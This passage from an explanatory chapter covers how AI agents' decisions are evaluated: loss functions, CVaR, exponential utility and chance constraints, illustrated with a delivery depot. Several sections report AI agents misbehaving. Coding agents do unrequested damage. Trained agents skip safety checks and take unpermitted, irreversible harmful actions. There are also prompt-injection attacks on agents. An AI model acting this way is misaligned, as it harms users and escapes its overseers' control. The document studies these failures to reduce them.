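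Meyerson and colleagues built a team of AI agents that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on pegs, in a million steps without an error. A new agent took each step, and several agents voted on it. Voting alone would not have been enough, because even a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each handover would limit the whole run's chance of success to at most 37%. The agents avoided handover failures by passing on the complete position of the disks instead of a summary.

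## Who sets the loss function, and how far do results depend on it?

The depot's expected losses all depend on two numbers, 5 for an extra delivery and 100 for a shortage. Someone at the depot has to set these numbers, since they don't come from the planner or the forecast, and another person might set them differently.

The 5 is easier to estimate, because an extra delivery uses fuel and a driver's time, and the depot has records of both. The loss from a shortage is harder to estimate. A shop's sales records show what it usually sells in a day, but not how many customers it will lose for good. Where money is a poor measure, people use hours of delay or repair work, or a scale of harm that runs from minor to severe.

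They can also ask an expert to compare gambles. Suppose a dispatcher says that paying for an extra delivery is as bad as a 5% chance of a shortage. If the dispatcher wants to minimise expected loss, the loss assigned to a shortage must be 20 times the loss assigned to a delivery. Only this ratio affects which planner is best, so the depot could use 50 and 1,000 instead of 5 and 100.

Past decisions can also be used to estimate the loss function, but often only roughly. Let $K$ be the loss from a shortage, and suppose a dispatcher has always sent an extra delivery after an alarm and never after a quiet forecast. Demand is high on 47% of nights with an alarm, so sending a delivery then makes sense only if $0.47K$ is more than 5, or $K$ is above about 10.6. After a quiet forecast the chance of high demand is 2.4%, so sending nothing makes sense only if $K$ is below about 207.5. Even years of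 consistent decisions would show only that $K$ lies between these two values, and the upper one is about 20 times the lower. This estimate also assumes that the dispatcher knows how accurate the forecast is.

### Why "deliver by noon" does not fix the losses

People usually give a planner a goal but no losses. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, looked at 67 papers on planning algorithms from three AI conferences in the 1990s. In 55 of them, a plan's success depended only on whether it reached the goal.

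A planner given only the goal "deliver by noon" can add up the probabilities of the outcomes in which the goods arrive by noon and choose the plan with the highest total. It treats all on-time deliveries as equally good, whether they use two gallons of fuel or ten. If one plan has a 90% chance of being on time and uses two gallons, and another has a 91% chance and uses ten, the planner chooses the second. But if the user cares about fuel at all, the first plan has the lower expected loss when the gap between the two probabilities is small enough. The same argument applies to late deliveries, which the planner treats as equally bad whether they arrive at 12:05 or the next morning.

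The planner's choice is therefore guaranteed to minimise expected loss only if the loss takes just two values, one for all successes and one for all failures, which is the 0–1 loss apart from the choice of units. Few people who say "deliver by noon" have such a loss in mind. They have not said how bad 12:05 would be, whether half the goods are better than none, or how much fuel the delivery is worth.

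### Adding lateness, partial success and fuel

Haddawy and Hanks fill these gaps without giving up the goal, because planning programs use goals to guide their search. They work with utility, which is loss with the sign reversed. In the simplest version of their model, the utility of a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$U(\tau)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i\,U_i(\tau)+k_R\,U_R(\tau).$$

Each $U_i$ measures how fully and promptly the plan achieves goal $i$, and $U_R$ measures its use of resources such as fuel. The weights $k$ represent how much of one the user would give up for another.

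One can add the terms like this only if the value of progress on one goal does not depend on progress on the others. Having a truck fuelled is not much use unless it is also loaded by 7 a.m., and vice versa, so the user should treat the two as a single goal. One can still add the terms when one goal makes another harder to reach. A muddy road to the depot makes it unlikely that a truck will arrive both on time and clean, but it does not change how much the user values either result.

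In one worked example, a truck has 240 minutes to deliver four tons of tomatoes, and tomatoes that arrive more than 40 minutes late are worthless. To find the loss from lateness, an interviewer asks the user to compare a small delivery right at the deadline with a gamble. If the gamble succeeds, the same small amount arrives in every one of the 40 minutes, and if it fails, nothing arrives. The user considers the two equally good when the gamble has a 2 in 41 chance of success. The user's answers to similar questions show that the value of a delivery falls at a constant rate as it gets later. The interviewer then asks what guaranteed delivery would be as good as a 50% chance of four tons. The user says two tons, and later answers confirm that value rises in proportion to weight.

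We can turn these answers into a simple loss function. Each ton adds 1 to the loss for every minute it is late, and a ton that never arrives adds 40. Haddawy and Hanks compare two plans that each deliver two tons. The first has a 50% chance of delivering both on time and a 50% chance of delivering one of them a minute late, so its expected loss from lateness is 0.5. The second has a 40% chance of delivering both on time and a 60% chance of delivering both a minute late, so its expected loss from lateness is 1.2. Both plans lose another 80 because two of the four tons required never arrive. A planner told only to deliver all four tons by the deadline would count both plans as certain failures and have no reason to prefer either.

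Fuel has a weight of 0.02. On the scale above, using ten gallons instead of none matters about as much as one ton arriving 1.6 minutes late. Haddawy and Hanks chose this weight for illustration, and a haulier might well set it much higher. They say that whether their assumptions are reasonable depends on the person and the problem, and that checking them is part of building the model.

### How much the depot's ranking depends on the cost of a shortage

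With a shortage cost of $K$, the expected loss is $0.1K$ for planner A (never send), 5 for planner B (always send) and $0.85+0.02K$ for planner C (follow the forecast), where 0.85 is planner C's expected delivery cost.

| Loss from a shortage | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C | Best planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.95 | A |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 1.25 | C |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 2.85 | C |
| 200 | 20 | 5 | 4.85 | C |
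| 300 | 30 | 5 | 6.85 | B |

Planners A and C have the same expected loss when $0.1K=0.85+0.02K$, so $K$ is about 10.6. B and C have the same expected loss when $5=0.85+0.02K$, so $K$ is 207.5. Planner C has the lowest expected loss of the three when $K$ is between these values. We inferred the same limits from the dispatcher's decisions, because both calculations find the values of $K$ for which following the forecast gives the lowest expected loss.

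A manager who knows only that a shortage costs between 50 and 150 can therefore choose planner C with confidence, although its expected loss could be anything from 1.85 to 3.85. Small errors near the limits don't matter much either. If a shortage actually costs 250, planner C's expected loss is only 0.85 a night higher than planner B's. If it costs 1,000, the difference is 15.85.

A claim about reliability should therefore state the range of losses over which it holds. For example, a report could say that planner C is the best of the three if a shortage is between about 2 and 41 times as bad as an extra delivery. Another depot with similar demand and a similar forecast can check that range against its own figures, whereas planner C's expected loss of 2.85 is of little use to a depot with other costs.

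Some comparisons hold for any reasonable losses. Doing the opposite of the forecast is worse than following it, however large the loss from a shortage. In the tomato example, a closed truck can take a mountain road or a valley road. The mountain road is quicker and uses less fuel, so it is the better choice for anyone who prefers early deliveries and low fuel use, however they weigh the two. With this kind of reasoning, Haddawy and Hanks cut 41 possible plans to 13 before using any numbers from the interview.

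### Severity weights set by convention

When Rabanser and colleagues scored the safety of AI agents, they gave a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. They did not base these weights on money or on the preferences of airline customers. They acknowledge that their choice of metrics, and of how to combine them, is subjective.

Most people would agree on the order of the three severity levels, but the conventional weights also make one high-severity violation exactly as bad as four low-severity ones. Suppose one agent commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs and another commits a low-severity violation in 5%. Their average severities are 0.01 and 0.0125, so the first agent looks safer. But if a high-severity violation, such as showing a customer someone else's personal data, is more than five times as bad as a low-severity one, the second agent is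 safer.

Fixed weights let researchers score many agents in the same way. If a benchmark also published the number of violations at each level, readers could try other weights.

### Harms without a common scale

Some people would refuse to say how many late deliveries are as bad as one injured driver. They may think no such number exists. Helzner (2026), in *Measuring AI Decision Quality*, notes that real decision makers may have incomplete preferences, and that a rule that never allows some constraints to be broken differs from one that puts everything on a single scale. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a decision theory in which two acceptable options can be incomparable rather than equally good.

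An evaluator can often compare agents without fixing an exchange rate between injuries and late deliveries. If one agent causes fewer of both than another, it is better whatever the rate. The people involved also don't need to agree on a rate if every rate they would defend gives the same ranking. An organisation can also reject plans whose risk of injury exceeds a set limit, and use expected loss to choose among the rest. These methods don't settle the choice when each agent is better on one kind of harm and the rates people defend give different rankings. The report should then give each kind of loss separately and leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it.

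### People who bear different losses

A single loss function can also hide who bears the loss. Suppose that of the 100 lost in a shortage, the depot pays 8 in compensation and the shop loses the other 92, while the depot pays for all extra deliveries.

| Planner | Depot's expected loss | Shop's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: never send | 0.80 | 9.20 | 10 |
| B: always send | 5 | 0 | 5 |
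| C: follow the forecast | 1.01 | 1.84 | 2.85 |

The depot would choose planner A, the shop would choose planner B, and planner C has the lowest total expected loss. If the depot sets the loss function from its own accounts, it will buy planner A and can truthfully report that no other planner has a lower expected loss.

Adding the two columns assumes that a loss to the shop matters as much as an equal loss to the depot. That is a judgement about fairness, which doesn't follow from decision theory. But an evaluator can at least publish the columns separately. The parties can also change who pays. If they raised the compensation in the contract to 30, planner C would have the lowest expected loss for the depot too, although the shop would still prefer a delivery every night.

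### Costs that nobody wrote down

A harm left out of the loss function has, in effect, a weight of zero. Suppose planner C can send each extra delivery by the ring road, for a loss of 5, or through a residential street, for a loss of 4.9. The loss function omits the night-time noise, which does residents a harm of 20 per delivery. A planner that minimises the stated loss will therefore use the residential street every time. Over 1,000 nights it sends about 170 deliveries that way, which reduces the depot's loss by 17 and does residents 3,400 of harm. A planner that chose routes at random would do half as much harm, so in this case optimising the stated loss better makes the total loss larger.

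Goals have the same defect in a more extreme form, since they leave out everything else. A resource term such as $U_R$ restores the losses that somebody has thought of. To find the others, the evaluator has to look at what the agent did, as in the tests of coding agents that passed their tasks while doing unrequested damage. Asking people outside the depot how a delivery affects them also helps. The evaluator should add each loss found this way to the loss function and recalculate the earlier results.

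### Does a best plan exist?

The philosopher Pollock makes a more radical objection in *Against Optimality*. He argues that outside limited problems there is usually no best plan, and without one there is no Bayes risk to compare an agent against.

In his example, an office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. Delivering to office 1 is slightly better than delivering to office 2, but delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than only delivering to office 1. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is better still, and one can nearly always improve a plan by adding another useful task. If the robot should adopt a plan only when there is no better alternative, it can never adopt any.

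Excluding plans that combine unrelated tasks can rule out the best plan. Pollock gives the example of a one-ton truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once might damage the truck, so the best plan is to make two trips, which combines two unrelated tasks. Comparing only plans that cover the robot's entire existence would ensure that nothing could be added to them, but it is impractical. A robot that took account of just 300 yes-or-no facts would need instructions for about $10^{90}$ situations, which is more than the estimated $10^{78}$ particles in the universe that Pollock cites.

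Pollock accepts that a best plan may exist for a carefully limited problem, such as a mail-delivery robot's. The depot is a problem of this kind, with only four policies to compare. Some limited problems have an obvious best plan despite having a vast number of possible states. In one of his examples, a player has 300 turns to remove 300 blocks from a table by pressing the button for each block. Half the blocks are greasy, and a press removes a greasy block only 10% of the time but always removes any other block. People quickly see that they should press each button once, because an untried block has a 55% chance of coming off, while a block that has failed must be greasy and has only a 10% chance.

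For open-ended work, Pollock proposes to judge changes to a plan instead of looking for the best one. If $M$ is everything the agent currently plans to do and $M'$ is the same after some change, the *marginal expected value* of the change is

$$EV(M')-EV(M),$$

and the agent should make the change whenever this is positive. In the depot's two-night problem, always sending a delivery after a shortage lowers planner C's expected loss from 6.1 to 5.74. The change is worth making whether or not a better one exists.

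His alternative still relies on expected values, so the objection weakens the case for expected loss less than the case for the Bayes risk and excess loss. An evaluator can give two agents the same tasks over the same period and compare their expected losses without knowing the best possible result. Fixing the tasks and the period also prevents a plan from looking better only because someone has added a task to it.

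### Accuracy implies losses too

Reporting accuracy to avoid these uncertain choices still assumes a loss function, because accuracy counts an unneeded delivery and a missed high-demand night as equally bad. At the depot, this amounts to setting $K$ at only 10, so that missing a high-demand night wastes 5, the same as an unneeded delivery. A manager who would never agree that a shortage is only twice as bad as a delivery could choose planner A for its accuracy without realising that the choice depends on that assumption.

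The answers that an accuracy test counts as correct may also contain hidden judgements. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of a system that decides which insurance claims need a specialist. The "correct" answer in the records may be one reviewer's opinion or the custom of one office, or it may reflect luck, if a badly handled claim happened to settle without trouble. *AI Decision Evaluation* (Helzner, 2026) points out that, because most of the claims in the test are routine, a system can agree with most of the records and still use a trade-off that the insurer would reject.

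A published loss of 100 may be wrong, but a shopkeeper can dispute it and anyone can repeat the calculation with another figure. The 100 may also look more precise than it is, which is another reason to publish the range with it.

### The evaluator's losses and the agent's apparent ones

The loss function used to judge an agent can differ from the one its developers trained it on. They may have rewarded it for passing tests or for answers that people rated highly, while the depot's managers care about shortages. The agent's choices may fit yet another loss function. Planner A's choices fit any shortage cost below about 10.6. They would also fit a cost of 100 if the planner wrongly put the chance of high demand below 5% every night. Its expected loss at the depot is 10 in either case, so the evaluator can judge it without knowing which explanation is right. Someone who wants to fix the planner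 does need to know, because better information about demand would help only if the planner is misjudging the chance of high demand.

Helzner has developed a way to test how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. Helzner (2026), in *From Decision Quality to SEU Sensitivity*, sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1, and supposes that the agent chooses option $r$ with probability

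$$P(r)=\frac{e^{\alpha\eta_r}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\eta_j}},$$

where $\eta_r$ is the expected utility of option $r$. If $\alpha$ is 0, the agent chooses at random. The larger $\alpha$ is, the more consistently it picks the best option. The formula describes the agent's choices and does not assume that it calculates utilities.

At the depot, an agent with an $\alpha$ of 20 would send the delivery after almost every alarm, because the two options then differ by 0.42. After a quiet forecast, the options differ by only 0.026, so the agent would send an unneeded delivery 37% of the time. Its expected loss would be about 3.65, still well below planner B's, because most of its mistakes happen when the choice is close.

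*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) applied the method to two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose how to handle insurance claims and which gambles to take, with 300 choices at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, GPT-4o's estimated $\alpha$ fell from about 110 to 52 on the gambles, and it also fell on the insurance claims. Claude showed no clear trend on either task, but temperature may still have affected it, because on the insurance claims the test would probably have missed even an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

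The method estimates $\alpha$ fairly precisely, but it reveals little about the agent's apparent beliefs and utilities, since many combinations of the two lead to the same choices. Gambles with stated probabilities should in theory separate beliefs from utilities, but in Helzner's simulations, replacing some of the other choices with such gambles narrowed the range of utility estimates by less than 1%. A low $\alpha$ is also ambiguous, because the agent may be consistently following some other rule.

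A high $\alpha$ does not show that the agent has the right losses. A planner that always minimised expected loss, but used a shortage cost of 8, would behave exactly like planner A. It would fit the standard perfectly, yet lose 10 a night at a depot where a shortage costs 100.

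## Is an average enough when failures are rare and severe?

Planner C's expected loss is 2.85 a night and planner B's is 5. These averages do not show that planner C loses 100 on about 20 nights in every 1,000, while planner B never loses more than 5.

To see it, we can average only the worst nights. In 1,000 nights, the worst 5% are 50 nights. For planner C, these are the 20 nights with a shortage and 30 of the 170 nights with an extra delivery, so its average loss on them is

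$$\frac{20\times100+30\times5}{50}=43.$$

Planner B's average over its worst 50 nights is 5. Planner A's is 100, because it runs short on 100 nights in 1,000.

### Averaging only the worst cases

The 43 is planner C's *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at 5%. The measure comes from finance, where *Agentic Trading* (2026) defines it as the expected loss beyond the *value at risk*, the loss at the edge of the worst 5%. For planner C, the value at risk is 5. But 170 nights have exactly this loss, and only 30 of them belong to the worst 50. A more general definition handles such ties. For the worst share $\alpha$ of cases,

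$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(L-\eta,0)]\right\}.$$

The best choice of $\eta$ is the value at risk. With $\eta=5$, only shortages count in the second term. They exceed 5 by 95 and occur on 2% of nights, so the result is 5 + 0.02 × 95 / 0.05 = 43. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the equivalent formula for rewards and adjusts $\eta$ along with the model during training.

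Someone has to choose $\alpha$, and the choice matters a great deal.

| Share of nights averaged | Planner B | Planner C |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 5 | 100 |
| Worst 5% | 5 | 43 |
| Worst 20% | 5 | 14.25 |
| All nights | 5 | 2.85 |

Planner C does better only if the share is above 57%, which few people would call a tail. A depot that minimised its nightly CVaR at 5% would therefore pay for a delivery every night.

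The ranking also depends on the period measured. Over 365 independent nights, planner B loses 1,825. Planner C loses about 1,040 on average and about 1,640 in the worst 5% of years, so it is better than planner B over a year, even by CVaR. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, explain this with the law of large numbers, but add that this argument applies only to someone who cares about the total. Their counterexample is an agent that gets each month's food from a lottery and cannot store any, so a good month does not make up for a month without food.

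### AI agents in a simulated supply chain

In 2026, researchers measured how widely the costs of AI planning agents vary in the MIT Beer Game, a supply-chain simulation. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order, and deliveries arrive after a delay. Each pays for the stock it holds and for the orders it cannot fill. Copies of the same language model played all four roles for 25 weeks, and the researchers compared the total cost with results from 12 groups of students, totaling more than 100 people.

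Two of the models, without any special preparation, beat the students. With budget limits and selected information about customer demand, the best agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with the human teams. The researchers then removed these aids and ran each model 30 times with exactly the same customer demand.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
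| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Since demand was the same in every run, all of this variation came from the agents' decisions. It grew over the weeks and from the retailer up to the factory, because each odd order changed the stock and backlogs on which later decisions were based. The researchers call this growth "agent bullwhip". Taking the most common of 10 or even 100 proposed orders each time did not prevent it. They conclude that the models lacked a sound ordering policy, so choosing their most common answer repeated the same errors.

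Training on simulated games with feedback on costs reduced both average and extreme costs. A simple spending limit also reduced both, and lowered the untrained Qwen model's highest cost by 45%. But training each role separately on its own costs made the supply chain perform worse than it did with no training.

In these results, the average and the tail lead to the same choice of model. Even the worst run of the untrained Qwen model had a lower loss than GPT-5 mini's average, so Qwen was the better choice both for a cautious buyer and for one who cared only about the average. Better decisions could remove much of the loss in the tail. For Planner C, however, the only way to reduce the tail with the same forecast is to pay for more deliveries.

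### Limits on how often a plan fails

A planner can also minimise cost while keeping the probability of failure below a limit. Goldman and Boddy's planner had such a limit but did not weigh costs. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, combine the two in the p-Sulu Planner, which plans routes for aircraft and spacecraft. In one of their examples, a small aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford with at most a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. If $x_t$ is the vehicle's position at time $t$ and $R_t$ the region where it has to be, the planner minimises a cost such as fuel, subject to

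$$P(x_t\in R_t\text{ for every required }t)\ge 1-\Delta.$$

Engineers call this a *chance constraint*. The probability on the left is hard to calculate because it involves many times and obstacles at once. The planner therefore gives each separate requirement $i$ its own limit $\delta_i$, with

$$\sum_i\delta_i\le\Delta.$$

The probability that at least one thing goes wrong is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, so a plan that meets all the small limits also meets the overall one. The planner then looks for the division of risk that allows the most efficient plan. Ono and colleagues compare the planner to a racing driver who stays well clear of the wall on the straight, where going close gains nothing, and uses up the permitted risk at the corners.

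In 100 simulations with a randomly placed obstacle and a 1% limit, the planner's routes failed 0.96% of the time on average. Dividing the risk equally gave a failure rate of only 0.02%, but the routes cost about 9% more. For another route, with limits of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, the planner's plans failed in 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095% of simulated flights. These results rely on a known model of the vehicle and of the disturbances that push it off course. The planner also checks for obstacles only at fixed time steps, so a route can cross one between checks.

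Ono and colleagues also tested a planner that minimised expected cost, with a penalty for every time step spent inside the obstacle. This planner used a simpler model of the vehicle. The table shows the probability of failure over 100 obstacle positions.

| Penalty | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 12.2% |

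With a collision penalty of 10, the planner sometimes went straight through the obstacle because the detour would have added more to the loss than the penalty did. That would be the right decision if a collision really did so little harm. But an operator who needs the failure rate to stay below 1% cannot find one penalty that guarantees this with a reasonable loss wherever the obstacle is.

A limit on the failure rate ignores how bad each failure is, and it gives the planner no reason to go below the limit, even where extra safety would cost almost nothing. It can also make a coin toss worthwhile, which minimizing expected loss never does. Suppose the depot allows shortages on at most 1% of nights, which rules out Planner C, at 2%. The cheapest permitted policy sends a delivery after every alarm and tosses a coin to decide whether to send one after a quiet forecast. Its shortage rate is exactly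 1% and its expected loss is 3.925.

A CVaR limit takes the size of failures into account. At the depot, a nightly limit of 20 would rule out planner C, whose CVaR is 43. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a related limit to language-model agents. Its measure also averages the worst cases but gives the most severe ones extra weight. The steps of a task share one risk budget. Before each step, the system samples several possible outputs, scores how harmful they would be, and checks whether the tail risk fits within the remaining budget. A risky early step therefore leaves less of the budget for later ones. With Llama3-70B, the method lowered the success rate of attacks placed in the user's prompt from 88% to 44%, and of attacks hidden in outside data from 46% to 14%. The agent's performance without attacks did not fall. The tests involved deliberate attacks,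 so they don't show how well the method prevents an agent's ordinary mistakes.

### Exponential utility

Instead of setting a limit, one can make large losses count for more before taking the average. Under *exponential utility*, a loss of $L$ counts as $e^{\lambda L}$, and a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. To return to the original units, we ask which certain loss would be equally bad. This is the *certainty equivalent*:

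$$\text{CE}_\lambda(L)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda L}].$$

When $\lambda$ is close to zero, this is almost the expected loss. For planner C, it is 4.22 at $\lambda=0.01$, 6.80 at $\lambda=0.02$ and 27.7 at $\lambda=0.05$. For planner B, it is 5 at every $\lambda$ because the loss never varies. The depot should therefore switch to planner B when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.0137. At that value, a shortage counts for 41.5 times as much as a delivery, the same ratio at which planner B overtook planner C when we raised the loss from a shortage to 207.5. For a single night, using exponential utility has the same effect as choosing a different loss function.

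Koenig and Simmons explain that the exponential has an advantage for longer plans, because with other curves the best action can depend on how much the agent has already spent. Suppose an agent's utility is minus the square root of its total cost, which makes it risk-seeking. It has to choose between a certain further cost of 0.48 and an equal chance of 0.10 or 1.00. If it has already spent 0.10, the gamble has the higher expected utility (−0.748 against −0.762). If it has already spent 1.00, the certain cost does (−1.217 against −1.232), even though the situation ahead is the same. A planner would have to work out a separate choice for every possible amount spent, and in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially.

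With exponential utility, past costs cancel out. If the agent has already lost $k$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(k+L)}]=e^{\lambda k}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda L}].$$

The factor $e^{\lambda k}$ is the same for every option, so it cannot change which one is best. Apart from plain expected cost, only exponential utility has this property. A planner can therefore work backwards from the goal, as it would for expected cost. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest attainable average of $e^{\lambda\times\text{remaining cost}}$ from state $s$, with $V=1$ at the goal. Then

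$$V(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\lambda c(s,a,s')}\,V(s'),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the step.

Koenig and Simmons use this to turn a risk-sensitive problem into an ordinary one. The method is simplest for an agent that seeks risk, such as a robot in a competition where only first place counts. Each step's factor is then below 1, so they can multiply it into the step's probability. In one example, a robot needs a minute to stack a block and succeeds 10% of the time. If each minute has a factor of one half, the new problem has a 5% chance of success, a 45% chance of a dropped block and a 50% chance of a dead end. The plan most likely to reach the goal in the new problem is also the best plan for the risk-seeking robot in the original. Any planner that maximises the chance of success can find it, even one that ignores costs.

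For a cautious agent the factors are above 1, so the new numbers can no longer be probabilities. The equations still work, but they can have a finite solution when the true average is infinite. Suppose a cautious robot keeps trying to stack the block until it succeeds, which takes 10 minutes on average. For any $\lambda$ above about 0.105, the average of $e^{\lambda L}$ is infinite, because the weights grow faster than the chance of a long delay shrinks. Yet the equation for $V$ has a finite solution, about −1.2 at $\lambda=0.2$. This can't be the true average, because an average of positive numbers can't be negative, but a program that didn't check for this would rate the plan as excellent.

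### Training against rare harm

In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply exponential utility to the training of language-model agents. Their test set, SafeTask, has 1,295 harmless requests from 64 areas of business. In about 12% of runs, a hidden hazard makes irreversible damage likely if the agent carries out the request directly. The agent can check first, but each check slightly lowers its reward.

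A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts with above-average rewards. Dong and colleagues' method, TAP, gives most of the weight to the worst attempts. The table shows how often the agents caused harm when the hazard was present, and how often they completed the task when the hazard was absent.

| Model | Harm, untrained | Harm, GRPO | Harm, TAP | Completion, GRPO | Completion, TAP |
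|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% | 98.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% | 99.5% | 94.8% |

Training with GRPO made every model more harmful, while TAP reduced harm in all of them. On a second test set, where the hazard was an action the agent had no permission to take, TAP reduced Qwen's harm rate from 31% to zero, while GRPO raised it to 86%. The TAP-trained Qwen model asked for permission in almost every run. But on SafeTask, all three models still caused harm in most of the runs with a hazard, even after TAP training.

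The obvious remedy is a larger penalty for harm. Dong and colleagues tried making it eight times as large, and GRPO's harm rates stayed above 94%. The reason lies in how GRPO scales rewards. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of $G$ attempts causes harm and the others all earn the same reward, the harmful one always scores

$$-\sqrt{G-1}.$$

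With eight attempts, this is −2.65 whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000. In groups where nothing goes wrong, the penalty has no effect, and the attempts that skipped the check score highest.

Dong and colleagues present their results as a failure of average reward, but they acknowledge that without GRPO's scaling, a larger penalty could favour checking. Acting directly also had the higher average reward on their test sets, so the rewards favoured skipping the check. A defender of expected loss could reply that the penalty was too small and that GRPO's scaling then prevented a larger one from correcting the problem. The experiment shows that current training can fail to account for rare harm, but it does not settle whether a well-chosen loss function would be enough.

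### Should the loss function include the caution?

Defenders of expected loss say that if one shortage is worse than 20 extra deliveries, the depot should give a shortage a loss above 100 and still take the average. Daniel Bernoulli made a similar argument in 1738 about a lottery whose average prize is infinite, although most people would pay only about ten dollars to play. He suggested that people average how much the money is worth to them. Koenig and Simmons calculate that someone who has $1,000 and values money by its logarithm should pay at most $10.95.

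Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave this idea a foundation in 1944 by proving that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. The result supports averaging utility rather than money, and the utility function can reflect any degree of risk aversion.

One of the axioms, independence, requires that a choice not depend on outcomes that are the same whichever option is chosen. CVaR can violate it. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a strike will close the depot tomorrow, with no loss under any planner, so the choice of planner matters only if the depot opens. The worst 5% of cases are then those in which it opens. Planner C's average loss in them is 2.85 and planner B's is 5, so a manager who goes by CVaR chooses C. If the strike is called off, the same manager looks at the worst 5% of an ordinary night, where C's average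 loss is 43 and B's is 5, and switches to B.

Critics reply that losses can ruin an organisation. Suppose the depot has to close for good after three shortages in one 30-night month. With planner C, the probability of closure is about 2.2% in any month and 23% over a year, and the expected loss of 2.85 a night does not reflect this risk. This is a strong objection to averaging nights one at a time, but the loss function can instead cover the whole month and include a large loss for closure. A better policy is then to follow planner C until the depot has had two shortages and send a delivery every night for the rest of the month. The depot never has to close, and its expected loss is about 2.94 a night, compared with 5 if it chose planner B from the start, as the nightly CVaR suggests.

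Legal limits are harder to turn into losses. If a regulator allows at most one failure in a million flights, an operator may not exceed that rate, however large the savings. A high enough penalty might keep the planner within the limit, but enforcing the limit directly is simpler, because Ono and colleagues' results show how much the failure rate varies under a fixed penalty.

The critics also point out that probabilities are often uncertain. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) distinguishes probabilities that are known or can be estimated from data from those that can only express someone's beliefs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers the first kind. Savage later extended the argument to personal beliefs, so averaging can be justified without exact frequencies. But his theorem does not ensure that the beliefs are accurate, and an average based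 on inaccurate beliefs can be badly wrong. Where nobody can form a reasonable belief, some organisations prefer the minimax rule.

### Disagreements about values and about estimates

Suppose two managers both prefer planner B. One thinks that a shortage does 250 of damage instead of 100. The other accepts the 100 but suspects that the forecast misses half of all high-demand nights instead of a fifth. Either belief makes planner B the better choice. The second manager's doubt is factual, and the depot can settle it by checking its records. Planner C remains better as long as the forecast misses fewer than about 43% of high-demand nights. Whether lost custom comes to 250 is also partly a factual question. But the depot can't use records to settle questions of value, such as how much risk of closing an owner should accept to save money, or whether one large loss to a single shop is worse than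 many small ones spread over the city.

Using a more cautious measure to cover doubts about the estimates makes it hard to tell later whether the caution is still needed, because better data would remove the doubt but leave the measure in place. A cautious measure also depends more heavily on the least certain numbers. Planner C's CVaR of 43 comes almost entirely from the 2% of nights with a shortage, and it would be 62 if the true share were 3%. *Agentic Trading* notes that CVaR in finance assumes that the pattern of losses stays the same over time and that analysts know how different losses move together.

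An AI agent's worst failures may not appear in testing. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined a method that scores how close a model comes to failure on each test input, then extends the trend of the highest scores to predict the worst case in use. They tried it on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The prediction was too low for all eleven models. Such forecasts fail badly when use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, because the common inputs carry too little information to infer the scores on the rare ones.

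They therefore trained the models to make the forecast more accurate. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and it lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error for one small model by a median factor of 3.3.

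## How is expected loss estimated, and how many trials does it take?

The expected losses in the depot example come from given probabilities. A real depot has to estimate its expected loss by running the planner on a sample of evenings and recording the loss from each decision. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Define the failures and give every outcome a loss, including runs that the agent doesn't finish.
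2. Describe the task distribution by sorting tasks into groups and estimating each group's share of real use.
3. Draw tasks at random from every group.
4. Run the agent several times on each task, carrying nothing over from one run to the next.
5. Score every run with the loss function.
6. Average the runs of each task, then the tasks in each group, and weight each group by its share of use.
7. Report an interval along with the average.

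Let group $k$ have share $w_k$ and $M_k$ tested tasks, and let $\bar L_{ki}$ be the average loss over the runs of task $i$ in that group. The estimate and its 95% interval are

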